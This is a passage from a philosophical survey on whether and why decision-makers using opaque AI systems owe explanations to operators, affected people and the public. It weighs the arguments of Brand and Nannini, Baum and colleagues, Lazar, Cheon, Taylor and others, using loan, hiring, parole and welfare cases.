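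But the stronger test excludes both too little and too much. It would not exclude a human officer who has never been poor and never will be, and to whom a refusal means nothing. If it requires both parties to be able to exchange reasons, it also excludes small children. Brand and Nannini acknowledge in a footnote that, for Korsgaard, reciprocity does not work for children and animals, but they reply that AI systems always replace fully rational adults, such as bank employees. That reply covers only the party making the decision. The person decided about may well be a child, as when a welfare office uses a model to assess a disabled child's need for care, and the official surely owes that child something.

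The simplest fix is to drop the symmetry requirement and require only that whoever owes a duty can act on reasons. The later steps still hold, because they concern only the officer. So does the claim that the bank's model owes the applicant nothing, since a program that only outputs 0.31 does not exchange reasons with anybody. The case for explaining the score to the officer does not depend on the claim that no AI system could ever owe anyone anything, which is much harder to defend.

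### Responsible operators need reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that the operator needs an explanation, but their argument doesn't involve swapping roles. They start from the idea that when an AI-supported decision wrongs someone, there should be a person it is fitting to blame.

Baum and colleagues use the example of April, a Black woman who applies for a management job at a company where Herbert is the human resources manager. If the company's software automatically rejects her because of her race and gender, there may be nobody to blame, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap". They give two reasons to close the gap. First, people who may be blamed have an incentive to be careful. Second, without anyone to blame, April would be in the same moral position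 as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when so many people helped build and use the system.

Blaming the developers or the managers who bought the software may not help. So many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to single one out, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen what it would do with April's application. It might even be the least biased system anyone could have built, in which case they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human to see each recommendation and make the final decision.

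Having Herbert approve the rejection is not enough, though, because people are morally responsible for doing something only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows an accredited system that he has good reason to think unbiased, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation might show that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert could then notice that the college was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system rated similar candidates.

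The problem is worse when Herbert's choice differs from the system's. Suppose he puts April among the top three applicants because of her experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language skills, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision to keep or drop her is arbitrary.

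Suppose the officer in the loan case knows that the applicant paid off 4,000 of the 12,000 debt last week. The officer cannot tell from the score of 0.31 alone whether the linear model took this into account. If an explanation shows that the model used the old figure, the officer can subtract 0.02 for each 1,000 repaid, which lowers the risk to 0.23, and approve the loan. Baum and colleagues would call this a disagreement of fact. In a disagreement of relation, the officer and the model use the same facts but weigh them differently. For example, the officer may think that student debt should count less than gambling debt, while the model treats them alike.

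Baum and colleagues prefer explanations that state which facts counted for or against a recommendation, and how strongly. In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. One possible explanation is that the system would have recommended April if not for the bribe. That explanation does not show whether the bribe counted against her character or merely made her Yale degree worthless as evidence of ability. Herbert might agree with one of these judgements but not the other.

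They also answer the complaint that a program has no motivating reasons. They use the term for whatever information played the relevant role in producing an output, whether or not the system was aware of it. On that definition, Brand and Nannini can speak of a system's reasons, as long as nobody concludes that the system judged them to be good reasons. Baum and colleagues add that an explanation must name information that really contributed to the output. If a post-hoc method attributed a score to the applicant's debt when the postcode had been decisive, the officer might sincerely adopt the debt as a reason to refuse and feel like an agent, while still passing on a decision based on the postcode.

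They conclude from all this that a system without explanations is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees. The first half of this dilemma is too hasty, because agreement between two separate assessments can be a good reason for more confidence. Herbert could also resolve some disagreements without an explanation, for example by interviewing April again. But an interview would probably not reveal a pattern in how long other people stayed in their jobs, so the second half holds in many of the cases where Herbert could learn something from the system.

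Herbert might rather not know, since ignorance excuses him and an explanation makes him easier to blame. Baum and colleagues can reply that people are indirectly responsible for what they do in ignorance if the ignorance is their own fault. An officer who did not read an available explanation would have no excuse.

### Relying on a proven instrument

The fourth premise is the weakest part of Brand and Nannini's argument. An officer who says "The system said so" could mean, "This model has predicted defaults accurately for years, and I lend only to people who are likely to repay." That is a good reason. It expresses a principle, and the officer could accept it as an applicant too. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing the chemistry, and nobody thinks this makes them instruments of the laboratory.

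Evidence that such reliance can be wise dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college freshmen. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude test did slightly better than counsellors who had those two figures, further tests and an interview. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter on human oversight that recounts the study, concludes that tested accuracy is enough for some predictions, provided that the errors do not fall unfairly on one group. For example, a court needs to know how often TrueAllele, a proprietary program that analyses mixed DNA samples, is right, but does not need an explanation of how it reached its result.

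The chapter holds that accuracy is no longer enough when a model predicts what the affected person will do, such as default on a loan. The prediction must also rest only on the person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to discover that those actions could have this result. A loan applicant's debts might pass this test, but a parent's bankruptcy would not. Applying the test therefore requires somebody to know which facts the model uses.

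This supports explanation but not the fourth premise, because it rests on fairness to the applicant, who should have had a chance to avoid the refusal, rather than on the officer's agency. The bank could also find out what it needs before using the model, by varying the inputs and watching the score. The chapter in fact argues against letting officers accept some predictions and override others, because they should not second-guess a tool that predicts better than people do, and the bank should not use one that predicts worse.

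Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a good track record can sometimes settle a disagreement without an explanation. But they argue that the human and the system often have equally good records, and that for many tasks it is hard to establish a record. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Average accuracy can also hide failures in particular cases. Doctors use algorithms to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, but researchers developed most of these algorithms on groups that were more than 95 per cent white, and there is strong evidence that the algorithms underdose Black patients. A doctor who knew only the overall record would have no reason to doubt the dose.

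These are good replies, but they narrow the premise. Operators give up their agency when they rely on a system without good evidence that it works for the kind of case in front of them, not simply when they cannot explain it. This premise still covers Herbert and probably many loan officers, but not the TrueAllele analyst. It also lets a bank meet some of its obligation by testing its model instead of explaining each score.

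### When nobody approves the decision

If the bank removes the officer and lets the model refuse people by itself, no operator is blindly endorsing its outputs, so an explanation has no operator's agency to restore. Taken literally, the argument implies that a bank that automated everything would have less of a duty to explain its decisions than one that kept its staff.

Brand and Nannini have a natural way to avoid this. They say that humans and AI systems "cannot co-exist in the same moral setting", which suggests that a machine should not make such decisions alone. Brand took this position in an earlier paper on war, arguing for a categorical ban on autonomous weapons because they cannot properly acknowledge the people they target. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka defends a similar view for civilian life, arguing that a person sentenced to life in prison by a court, or denied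 life-saving treatment by an insurer, deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what is at stake.

A ban is plausible for prison sentences, but hardly for every small overdraft. Baum and colleagues also want a human to make most serious decisions, but they allow exceptions where the stakes are very low, as in film recommendations, or where there is no time to hand over control, as in some self-driving cars. The duty could instead lie further up the organisation. Brand and Nannini allow that a group can hold a duty because of its social position, and the managers who chose the cut-off of 0.25 did make a decision. On this reading, the managers need to understand the model. But they need to understand it as a policy, and knowing why a policy is sound would not help them notice that a clerk had typed 12,000 instead of 1,200.

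The philosopher Sass has challenged the need for a human decision-maker. As Brand summarises the objection in a 2025 reply, algorithms may do better than people even at fairness and compassion, and human-centred communication could preserve what is valuable in Brand's account without giving people discretion over the decision. A bank, for example, might let the model decide and employ people to discuss refusals with applicants. Unlike Brand and Nannini's argument, this proposal at least guarantees that somebody talks to the applicant.

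### Telling the applicant

An officer could satisfy all six steps by studying the explanation carefully, agreeing with it and sending the applicant a one-line refusal. If duties of this kind are to replace or support a right to explanation, the argument needs a further step to show that the officer must also tell the applicant the reasons.

Brand and Nannini would probably point to their requirement that both parties be "reason-sharing agents". But people can share reasons either by accepting the same ones, as two strangers might both think that lenders should not lend to people who cannot repay, or by telling each other their reasons. The test of swapping roles requires only the first, because the officer can ask "Would I accept this refusal in the applicant's place?" without contacting the applicant.

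The best reply is that the officer should not be the only one to run the test. Brand and Nannini describe the two parties as communicating their positions to each other, and an applicant who never hears the reasons cannot say whether they are acceptable. The officer may also imagine the applicant's position wrongly. Someone who has never had irregular work may think it reasonable to expect a steady monthly income, and would learn otherwise by explaining the refusal to a seasonal worker. This makes it attractive to require that the officer explain the reasons to the applicant, but that requirement adds to the original argument. It is also close to Vredenburgh's point about representation, which she used to support a right.

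Baum and colleagues are more explicit about the gap. They note that an explanation also makes Herbert "answerable", meaning he can cite the reasons that he took to justify his decision. He needs this ability to tell April his reasons, but it does not oblige him to tell her. They do say that she seems to deserve an explanation, but they offer this as an intuition and argue mainly that she should also have someone to blame.

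A duty to make systems explicable also leaves open who should receive the explanations. Cheon proposes such a duty in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* and lists this question among the unresolved issues. The proposed duty is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. A developer could fulfil it by giving the bank a model that its staff can understand. The applicant would still learn nothing unless the officer owed them an explanation as well as a decision made for good reasons.

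## Duties of decision-makers to those they decide about and to the public

Many scholars object to using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, but they have not agreed on why a transparent system would be better. *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes breaks these duties. On this view, a loan officer who owes an applicant no explanation might still owe the applicant a proper decision. Unlike Brand and Nannini's argument, this one does not depend on whether the two sides could swap roles.

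### Considering the applicant

The duties are epistemic and practical, so they apply to what a decision-maker believes about a person and how the decision-maker then acts. Suppose the applicant enclosed a letter from an employer saying that a temporary job became permanent last month. An officer who believes the score of 0.31 without reading the letter has not considered the evidence. With an opaque model, even a conscientious officer could not tell whether the score already reflected the new job.

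Parole shows the practical side better, because a board may know that a prisoner has a 31 per cent chance of reoffending and still have to decide whether that is too high. The answer depends on whether the likely offence is shoplifting or assault, and on how many more years the prisoner would otherwise serve. A board that releases everyone below a fixed score leaves this weighing to whoever chose the score, who may never have thought about it. It is less clear how much practical consideration a private bank owes. A bank can reasonably care mainly about being repaid, though it should at least not refuse people for reasons unrelated to repayment.

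The officer breaks this duty while deciding, so an applicant who never asks for an explanation has the same complaint as one who demands an explanation. Grant and colleagues treat such a breach as "a weighty consideration" against using opaque systems, but a stronger reason could outweigh it. For instance, a hospital might be justified in using an opaque model to allocate kidneys if the model saved many more lives than any method its doctors could understand.

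A duty to consider people is different from a duty to explain decisions to them. A bank that refused everyone in a certain postcode, and said so, would be explaining its decisions without considering its applicants. Another bank might check which facts its model relies on and where it goes wrong, let officers correct it for seasonal workers, and then send one-line refusals. That bank seems to have considered its applicants, but they would have no way of knowing. An applicant who suspects that nobody read the employer's letter cannot show this without learning how the bank decided. Explanations therefore help people detect breaches of the duty to consider them, although an inspector with access to the files could also detect such breaches.

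Closer attention can also make decisions worse. The counsellors in Sarbin's study did slightly worse than a formula. If loan officers are like them, reading letters and adjusting scores could lead them to refuse more people who would have repaid. The bank might reply that using the most accurate method available is the best way to consider applicants. That plausibly meets the epistemic duty, provided the bank has checked how well the method works for people like this applicant. But however accurate its method is, the parole board must still decide how much risk is too much.

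Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision, can themselves be inconsiderate, as Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency*. On the bank's linear model, the applicant could get under the cut-off by paying off just over 3,000, by earning just over 12,000 more a year, or by waiting just over six years for a longer credit history. If the bank passes on only one of these options, someone has to decide how to choose it. Pamuk argues that choosing at random, or by a technical measure such as the smallest change, may give too little consideration to the applicant's interests, while choosing whatever seems best for the applicant is paternalistic.

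The stakes are higher in child protection, where some American agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines parents who learn from such a system that they can keep their child if they quit alcohol or move. They would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question why the change mattered. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live. Offering several options, as Vaassen suggests, would make this less oppressive but would not let the parents challenge the reasoning.

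### Information as a form of respect

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that people can have a claim to information even when nobody has made a careless decision about them, but they begin with two cases of extreme carelessness.

The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, for a job. Her background report included a charge of intending to manufacture and sell methamphetamine, which belonged to a different Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint, which supplied the report, had the address and Social Security number it needed to tell the two women apart, but its "instant" product did not use them. She later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. One had a policy of never changing its records when people pointed out mistakes.

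Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of the complex had him screened with CrimSAFE, a program that reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving its date, nature or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager refused him. This was a clear failure of consideration, because the manager judged Mikhail by a record the manager had not seen and did not ask whether he was physically able to commit a crime. The manager also could not have explained the decision to Carmen, beyond saying that the program had flagged her son.

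Rubel and colleagues think that Taylor and Arroyo suffered an informational wrong on top of the material harm. Their first argument appeals to practical agency, the ability to act on one's own values. A person has a claim to information about a decision system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The information would advance the person's practical agency.
2. It would do so because the system has restricted that agency.
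3. The system's effects bear heavily on significant parts of the person's life.
4. The information would let the person correct or mitigate those effects.

The claim is stronger if the system is supposed to judge people on things they are responsible for, such as crimes, and if it makes errors. Taylor met every condition. But her case shows how little an explanation can achieve alone, because she knew about the false charge and some companies still would not fix it. Rubel and colleagues therefore add a separate claim to correct false information.

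Their second argument covers people who can no longer do anything about a decision, like Arroyo when she learned why the complex had refused her son. It appeals to cognitive agency, the ability to decide for oneself what to believe about one's situation. They build on the philosopher Thomas Hill's view that even a kind lie can violate someone's autonomy, whether or not it changes what they do, because it keeps them from understanding the world properly. Withholding information about something important can have the same effect. This argument's only condition is that the system affects a significant part of someone's life.

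This second claim requires less detail than the first. Arroyo would not need technical documents, but she would need to know that an automated system had checked her son without accounting for his current condition. She would have a much weaker claim to know the business plans of CoreLogic, the company behind CrimSAFE.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that supplies background checks must either notify the person or maintain strict procedures to keep its information complete and up to date. Rubel and colleagues argue that compliance is not enough, because a notice can arrive too late for the person to respond. Their argument also implies that a perfectly careful company would still owe people something. This seems right. A family whose relative died after an insurer refused to pay for treatment would want to know why, and their interest in knowing seems to persist even if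 the refusal was correct and the answer could no longer help anyone.

It is less clear who has to satisfy the claim. The apartment manager did not have the information, and CoreLogic had no direct dealings with Arroyo. Rubel and colleagues say their principles do not settle exactly what information a person needs, who should receive it or what may override the claim. They suggest that Taylor might even have a claim that her prospective employer learn about ChoicePoint's flaws. They also write both of "rights" to information and of what people "owe" each other, so their view could equally count as a defence of a right.

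### Why the public has a stake

Lazar thinks that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. His argument starts with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Computational systems can concentrate power among very few people. For example, American courts deciding whom to detain before trial use COMPAS, a secret program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If the chief executive of the company that owns COMPAS told the engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness, the change could affect defendants in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could influence so many bail decisions without going through legislatures or the courts.

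Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify such power. The powerful must also exercise it legitimately, which means staying within set limits, applying known rules consistently and answering to people who contest their decisions. They must also have proper authority, which he thinks comes from the community's authorisation. These standards protect individual freedom, social equality and a community's ability to govern itself. Even a wise and benign dictator would fail them, and people would have reason to overthrow him simply for being a dictator.

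Lazar then adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the powerful meet these standards. Otherwise nobody could hold the powerful to account. He also makes the stronger claim that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals are not equals, because a social relation consists partly in how the people in it understand it. This seems too strong, since a welfare office that secretly treated all claimants alike would be treating them equally even if they had every reason to doubt it. But the weaker point about accountability is enough for his argument.

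Lazar makes a separate argument about authority, using a town that appoints 1,000 special litter constables. A computer selects them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. Since none of the constables can prove they were appointed, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any authority over you. That is convincing, but a badge and a public register would solve the problem without explaining why this constable singled you out. The example supports a duty to prove one's authority more than a duty to give reasons.

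If the public must be able to check how the powerful make decisions, the powerful must be able to explain them. They need to be able to produce an explanation when called on, but do not have to send one to everyone they decide about. They can often explain a whole system rather than each decision, depending on the stakes and what is feasible. The explanation should suit a reasonable citizen, and need not be tailored to people who can't or won't follow it. In a footnote, Lazar calls Vredenburgh's individual right "orthogonal (and complementary)" to his own argument, so he is not trying to replace it.

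Suppose a welfare office uses an unauthorised method to refuse a benefit to a claimant who was not entitled to it. Lazar thinks the claimant might have no valid complaint, while the rest of the public clearly would. On Grant and colleagues' view, the claimant could still complain that the office did not properly consider them. The two accounts therefore disagree about who is wronged, even when they condemn the same decision.

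### What the public should be able to find out

Lazar wants explanations to cover much more than the factors in a score. People need to know what rules the system applies and what data its builders used. He mentions Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition model on illicitly collected data. They also need to know whether the system treats like cases alike, which an investigator can test by changing a morally irrelevant feature, such as race, and seeing whether the result changes.

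They should also know how robust a decision is. The bank's engineers might have built two equally accurate models and chosen one arbitrarily. If the chosen model put the applicant's risk at 0.31 and the other put it at 0.22, an explanation of the first score might correctly cite the applicant's debts but omit that the refusal depended on the engineers' arbitrary choice. An ordinary refusal letter would not mention this, and the applicant would not know to ask.

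Accountability also requires a record of who made the important choices and who authorised them. Governments have left much of online copyright enforcement to digital platforms, which avoid liability by promptly blocking pirated material. The platforms therefore have an incentive to remove too much, and Lazar argues that in doing so they rewrite copyright law without authority.

Finally, when officials act in the public's name, Lazar thinks the public should have some access to their reasons. He compares two people who make the same successful choices, one by following a horoscope and getting lucky, the other by understanding why the choices were right. The second seems more self-determining, and Lazar thinks the same is true of communities. This is his best argument for explanation itself, as opposed to other kinds of checking. Still, a community that adopts an opaque model after years of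 successful trials has good evidence for relying on it, unlike someone who trusts a horoscope. The community doesn't understand the particular decisions, but that is a smaller loss. Lazar does allow that self-determination comes in degrees.

### Lazar's answers to objections

One objection is that the powerful need only justify their decisions by showing that those decisions were permissible. Lazar replies that such a justification addresses whether they used power well, but not how they reached the decision or whether they were entitled to make it. And the public may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified.

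Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar answers that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and both usually want the same thing. These conditions may all be missing when an agency predicts human behaviour. There may be no reliable way to check the predictions, and acting on them can change the outcome. This is a good answer, but it implies that an agency could reduce its duty to explain by testing its system thoroughly and earning the public's trust.

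Lazar thinks critics exaggerate when they doubt that humans can explain their own decisions any better than machines can. He adds that institutions can describe their procedures, evidence and stated rationale without examining anyone's private motives. In reply to the worry that people will game a system they understand, he says the public's representatives can receive the explanation in confidence. An army, for example, should explain its targeting in a secure setting to those who oversee it, but not to the enemy. An individual right to explanation could not easily accommodate this, because the people affected are the ones who must not know.

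Lazar also recognises exceptions "to do with individual sovereignty, and trust". Some choices, such as whom to give a present to or form a close relationship with, are entirely a person's own, and nobody can demand that they choose in a particular way. Apart from these exceptions, he accepts that something of overwhelming moral importance can justify power that is illegitimate or unauthorised.

The most important objection for the loan applicant is that private companies are not governments. Lazar distinguishes between power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf and merely by its leave. A welfare office acts in the public's name. A platform that enforces copyright law acts on the public's behalf, and Lazar holds it to much the same standards as the welfare office. Companies with ordinary market power act by the public's leave. They must show they have permission to operate, but the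 standards of legitimacy may not apply to them.

An ordinary bank seems to belong in this last group, although Lazar uses creditworthiness as an example of the decisions that concern him. If so, on his argument the bank might have to show the public little more than its licence. He could reply that access to credit is so important that lenders together govern people's lives, much as platforms do. He rejects the view that accepting a company's terms settles the matter, because consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and because the data one person agrees to share can reveal things about others who never agreed.

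Pamuk thinks arguments like Lazar's leave open what a good explanation for the public would be. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Disclosing the phrases that the system weighted most heavily would not have shown the public whether the policy was defensible. Pamuk therefore proposes "system-level justifications", which defend a system's overall distribution of benefits and burdens by standards set through politics. Pamuk argues that technical transparency mostly empowers private AI experts, who can interpret the details and may obscure them. Confidential briefings have the same problem, since the representatives who receive them may depend on the same experts.

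### Starting from a general principle

Two philosophers have proposed general principles that systems should be made understandable. Both say who should benefit from these principles, although a duty to make systems understandable might seem to be owed to no one in particular.

Cheon's prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable applies in morally significant situations, such as hiring and lending. The duty falls primarily on developers, because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable. The organisations that order and manage systems must have the developers do so, and regulators must make sure it happens. A developer that sells a bank an inexplicable scoring model breaks the duty, and so does the bank if it fails to ask for an explicable one.

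Cheon thinks both the officer and the applicant should get explanations. The officer needs them to decide whether to accept a score, and the applicant needs them to have warranted trust in the system, which is different from feeling confident about it. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon treats trustworthiness as competence combined with responsiveness to the person relying on you. The larger system of developers, officers and institutions can be responsive in this way, even though a program cannot.

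The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that an explanation is useless to an applicant who doesn't know what a reasonable debt-to-income ratio is. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary for judging a decision without being sufficient. Cheon is right, and this reply fits well with Vredenburgh's proposal to give people free access to experts, who could supply the missing knowledge.

Cheon allows many considerations to override the duty to explain. A hospital may prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that is easier to explain, and an emergency service may not have time for explanations. Explaining how a system assessed a job applicant could reveal sensitive personal information. Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. Taken literally, this condition would let any affected person block the trade-off, even if they object only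 because they expect to do badly. Acceptance through some fair public process would be a more workable standard.

People do not demand explanations for every opaque technology. Cheon accepts that people can take a pill without knowing how it works, as long as it has been proven safe and effective and they know when to use it. Cheon thinks people also expect fairness from algorithms, and that nobody can ensure this without explanations. This overlooks tests of outcomes, such as the EEOC's comparison of hiring rates, which can reveal some unfairness even if nobody understands the model. But an applicant could not learn from such tests whether the system had used a wrong figure.

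In *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, Hayes (2020) derives a duty of transparency from more basic duties. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that there are several such duties, which people can know by intuition and which can conflict. They include keeping promises, being just, helping others and improving oneself. Hayes uses an expanded list by Robert Audi, who connects it to Kant's principle that one should treat people as ends and never merely as means.

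The duty of transparency is derived from five of these duties. Sharing knowledge helps others, and people often need knowledge to improve themselves. Transparency requires true information, which connects it to the duty not to lie. Depriving people of knowledge would be unjust. And those who take on certain kinds of power arguably make an implicit promise to be open. Transparency here means making an object, such as an algorithm, "knowable" to the relevant people. Publishing information is not enough, because people must also be able to find and understand it.

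Some of these arguments are weak. A bank does not lie by withholding an explanation. People owe the duty of self-improvement to themselves, so it does not obviously require a bank to do anything. Withholding knowledge is unjust only if someone was entitled to it, which the argument has to establish. The argument from an implicit promise is more persuasive, at least for police forces and other public bodies. The duty to help others also gives the bank a reason to explain, but it is a reason to help in many other ways too, such as offering a lower interest rate, which the applicant might prefer.

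Hayes describes the duty as "overridable but ineradicable". The Chicago police used an algorithm to score people from 1 to 500 on their risk of being involved in gun violence, whether as victims or perpetrators. Publishing the full list would have exposed everyone on it to serious harm, so the duty not to harm them outweighed the duty to publish it. But the risk of harm would not have justified hiding the list's existence, which Hayes thinks should probably always be public. On Ross's theory, overriding one duty can create another, such as a duty to make amends. A bank with a good reason for secrecy might therefore owe the applicant something in place of an explanation, perhaps a new review by another officer.

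People's duties to be transparent depend on their roles. The developer is responsible for the algorithm, and the police are responsible for how they use it. Hayes extends this duty to journalists, who have a role in informing the public. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016 and found that it wrongly predicted reoffending about twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones (44.9 per cent against 23.5 per cent). The general public can also claim information, and people have an especially strong claim when the police or other coercive authorities use an algorithm to judge them.

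Basing the duty on roles explains why the loan officer might owe the applicant an explanation when a cleaner who happened to read the file would not. But institutions define many of their own roles. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants lost their caseworkers. If the duty to explain belonged only to the caseworkers, the state could have ended it by eliminating their jobs. The duty more plausibly belongs to the welfare office, which must then appoint someone to carry it out.

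### Care without explanation

Comparing two hypothetical welfare offices helps show which of these duties require explanation. The careful office tests its model thoroughly, has staff read every file and corrects its mistakes, but tells nobody how it decides. The open office publishes all its rules, including one to refuse everyone who applies on a Friday because the staff are busy.

| Account | The careful, silent office | The open, careless office | Who may complain |
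|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Probably does its duty | Breaks its duty | The claimant |
| Rubel and colleagues | Breaks its duty when the stakes are high | Gives the information it owes, but may wrong claimants in other ways | The claimant |
| Lazar | Breaks its duty, unless the public's representatives can check it | Is public about a rule that is not legitimate | Any member of the public |
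| Cheon | Breaks its duty, unless something weightier overrides it | Is explicable but not trustworthy | Claimants, and staff who cannot understand the model |
| Hayes | Breaks its duty, unless something weightier overrides it | Is transparent but unjust | Claimants and the public |

The Friday rule shows that explanation is never enough. The silent office is a harder case because its decisions are as good as the staff could make them. The office might still meet Lazar's requirement by opening its records to a parliamentary committee, without telling the claimants anything. For Cheon, the office could partly make up for its silence by giving people other good grounds for trust, such as independent tests. Only Rubel and colleagues' argument from cognitive agency clearly requires someone to tell claimants about their own cases, even when the decisions are correct and telling them would change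 nothing.

The office would also struggle to be this careful without explaining anything internally. Staff who read a file need to know what the model has already taken into account, and whoever corrects a mistake has to find out how it happened. Once the office has done this properly, it has much of what a claimant would want to know. It could still have good reasons to keep some of that confidential, but it could no longer say that an explanation would be too hard to produce.

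## The case against a general right, and whether it also tells against duties

The careful welfare office could have explained its decisions because its staff had worked out what their model was doing, but an office with a more complex model might be unable to. Several philosophers deny that people have a general right to an explanation even from an office that could give one. They mostly write about rights rather than duties, but their arguments may also count against a duty to explain.

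### Rare cases and heavy burdens

Karlan and Kugelberg consider three versions of the right. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second rests on public reason, roughly the idea that a state must justify its power on grounds that all its citizens can accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want.

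The loan case illustrates all three complaints. If the bank already lets applicants see and correct the data it holds about them, an explanation may add nothing. If the bank's model is too complex, nobody can produce an explanation. And if the worry is racial discrimination, a regulator who compares refusal rates will probably find it sooner than applicants reading their own explanations.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a general right.

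Explanations may be worth requiring even if they rarely reveal an error. Few houses burn down, but it is reasonable to require smoke alarms in all of them because nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year, and 50 of those refusals rest on errors that only an explanation would reveal. If each explanation costs 20, explaining every refusal costs 200,000, or 4,000 for each error revealed. That seems too much for a small overdraft but cheap for a mortgage. The bank could also explain only when someone asks. If 1,000 people ask, including 40 of the 50, it spends 500 for each error revealed. These invented figures show that the strength of the objection depends on the stakes and on how much more likely people with a real grievance are to ask than others.

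Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, the bank might still have a duty to explain in the rare cases where nothing else would help. This duty does not have to protect a widespread interest, because it does not bind every bank in every case. Cheon's and Hayes's duties already work this way, since weightier considerations can override them. The bank would need some policy for finding these cases, such as explaining whenever an applicant disputes a fact. If it owes the explanation to that applicant, then by correlativity the applicant has a claim to it. So rarity is an objection to a general rule, whether the rule is a right or a duty.

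Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of policy. For example, a health service may use statistical models to decide which drugs to fund, and few people think it must explain the statistics to every patient. This complaint is fair against laws that single out automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, but it has less force against Vredenburgh, whose proposed right applies whether or not AI is used.

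But a right that also covers human decisions demands much more. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that there are good reasons for people to have explanations, but points out that a right also requires those reasons to justify the burden it would impose. Taylor thinks this burden would be enormous. Banks, schools, hospitals and police forces would face far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever did, and whole industries would have to change how they work.

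Taylor admits that difficulty is no objection in itself if the case for the right is strong enough. Vredenburgh would reduce the burden by having institutions publish general rules and by giving people free advisers. The objection is easier to answer for a prima facie duty, which gives way when the burden is too great. A large lender might have to explain a refusal that a village credit union could leave unexplained. But somebody has to judge when the burden is too great, and if the lender does, applicants may get few explanations.

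### Reasons a model does not have

Taylor's other objections are more serious, because they suggest that nobody could give people the explanations they want. They start from a common view in the philosophy of science that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a "difference maker", a factor without which it would not have happened. For example, someone throwing a rock helps to explain why a window broke if the window would not have broken otherwise. A good explanation must also suit the purposes of whoever is asking.

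Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application and says that the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. This is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for one who wants to know whether the bank is being fair. Loan history might matter because it shows how responsibly people borrow, or only because it goes along with being well off, which would be a worse basis for lending. Taylor says that to judge fairness, the applicant needs to know why loan history made a difference.

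Taylor sees two obstacles. In complex models, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify the difference makers. And even if someone could, the model has no reasons for its decisions. It does not help that an ideal observer could explain the decision in principle, because the point of explanations is that actual people can use them. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on the AI Act and the GDPR, similarly calls legal rights to explanation a reassuring but misleading response to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

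Defenders can reasonably reply that the bank can identify difference makers by running the same application again with a longer loan history and checking whether the result changes. Pamuk, who is critical of such counterfactual explanations, agrees that they are easier to get from an opaque model than a full account of everything that influenced the result. Researchers now treat them as the standard way to help people understand a decision, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which examines how far they also help people contest one. Their limit here is that the applicant learns only that a longer loan history would have changed the result, not whether it should have.

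Defenders of a right to explanation can look to the people involved for reasons. Someone at the bank decided to give the model data on loan history, and someone decided to act on its scores. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons hidden too. But a right to explanation is meant to overcome secrecy, and a law could make companies more open. Taylor even says that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons.

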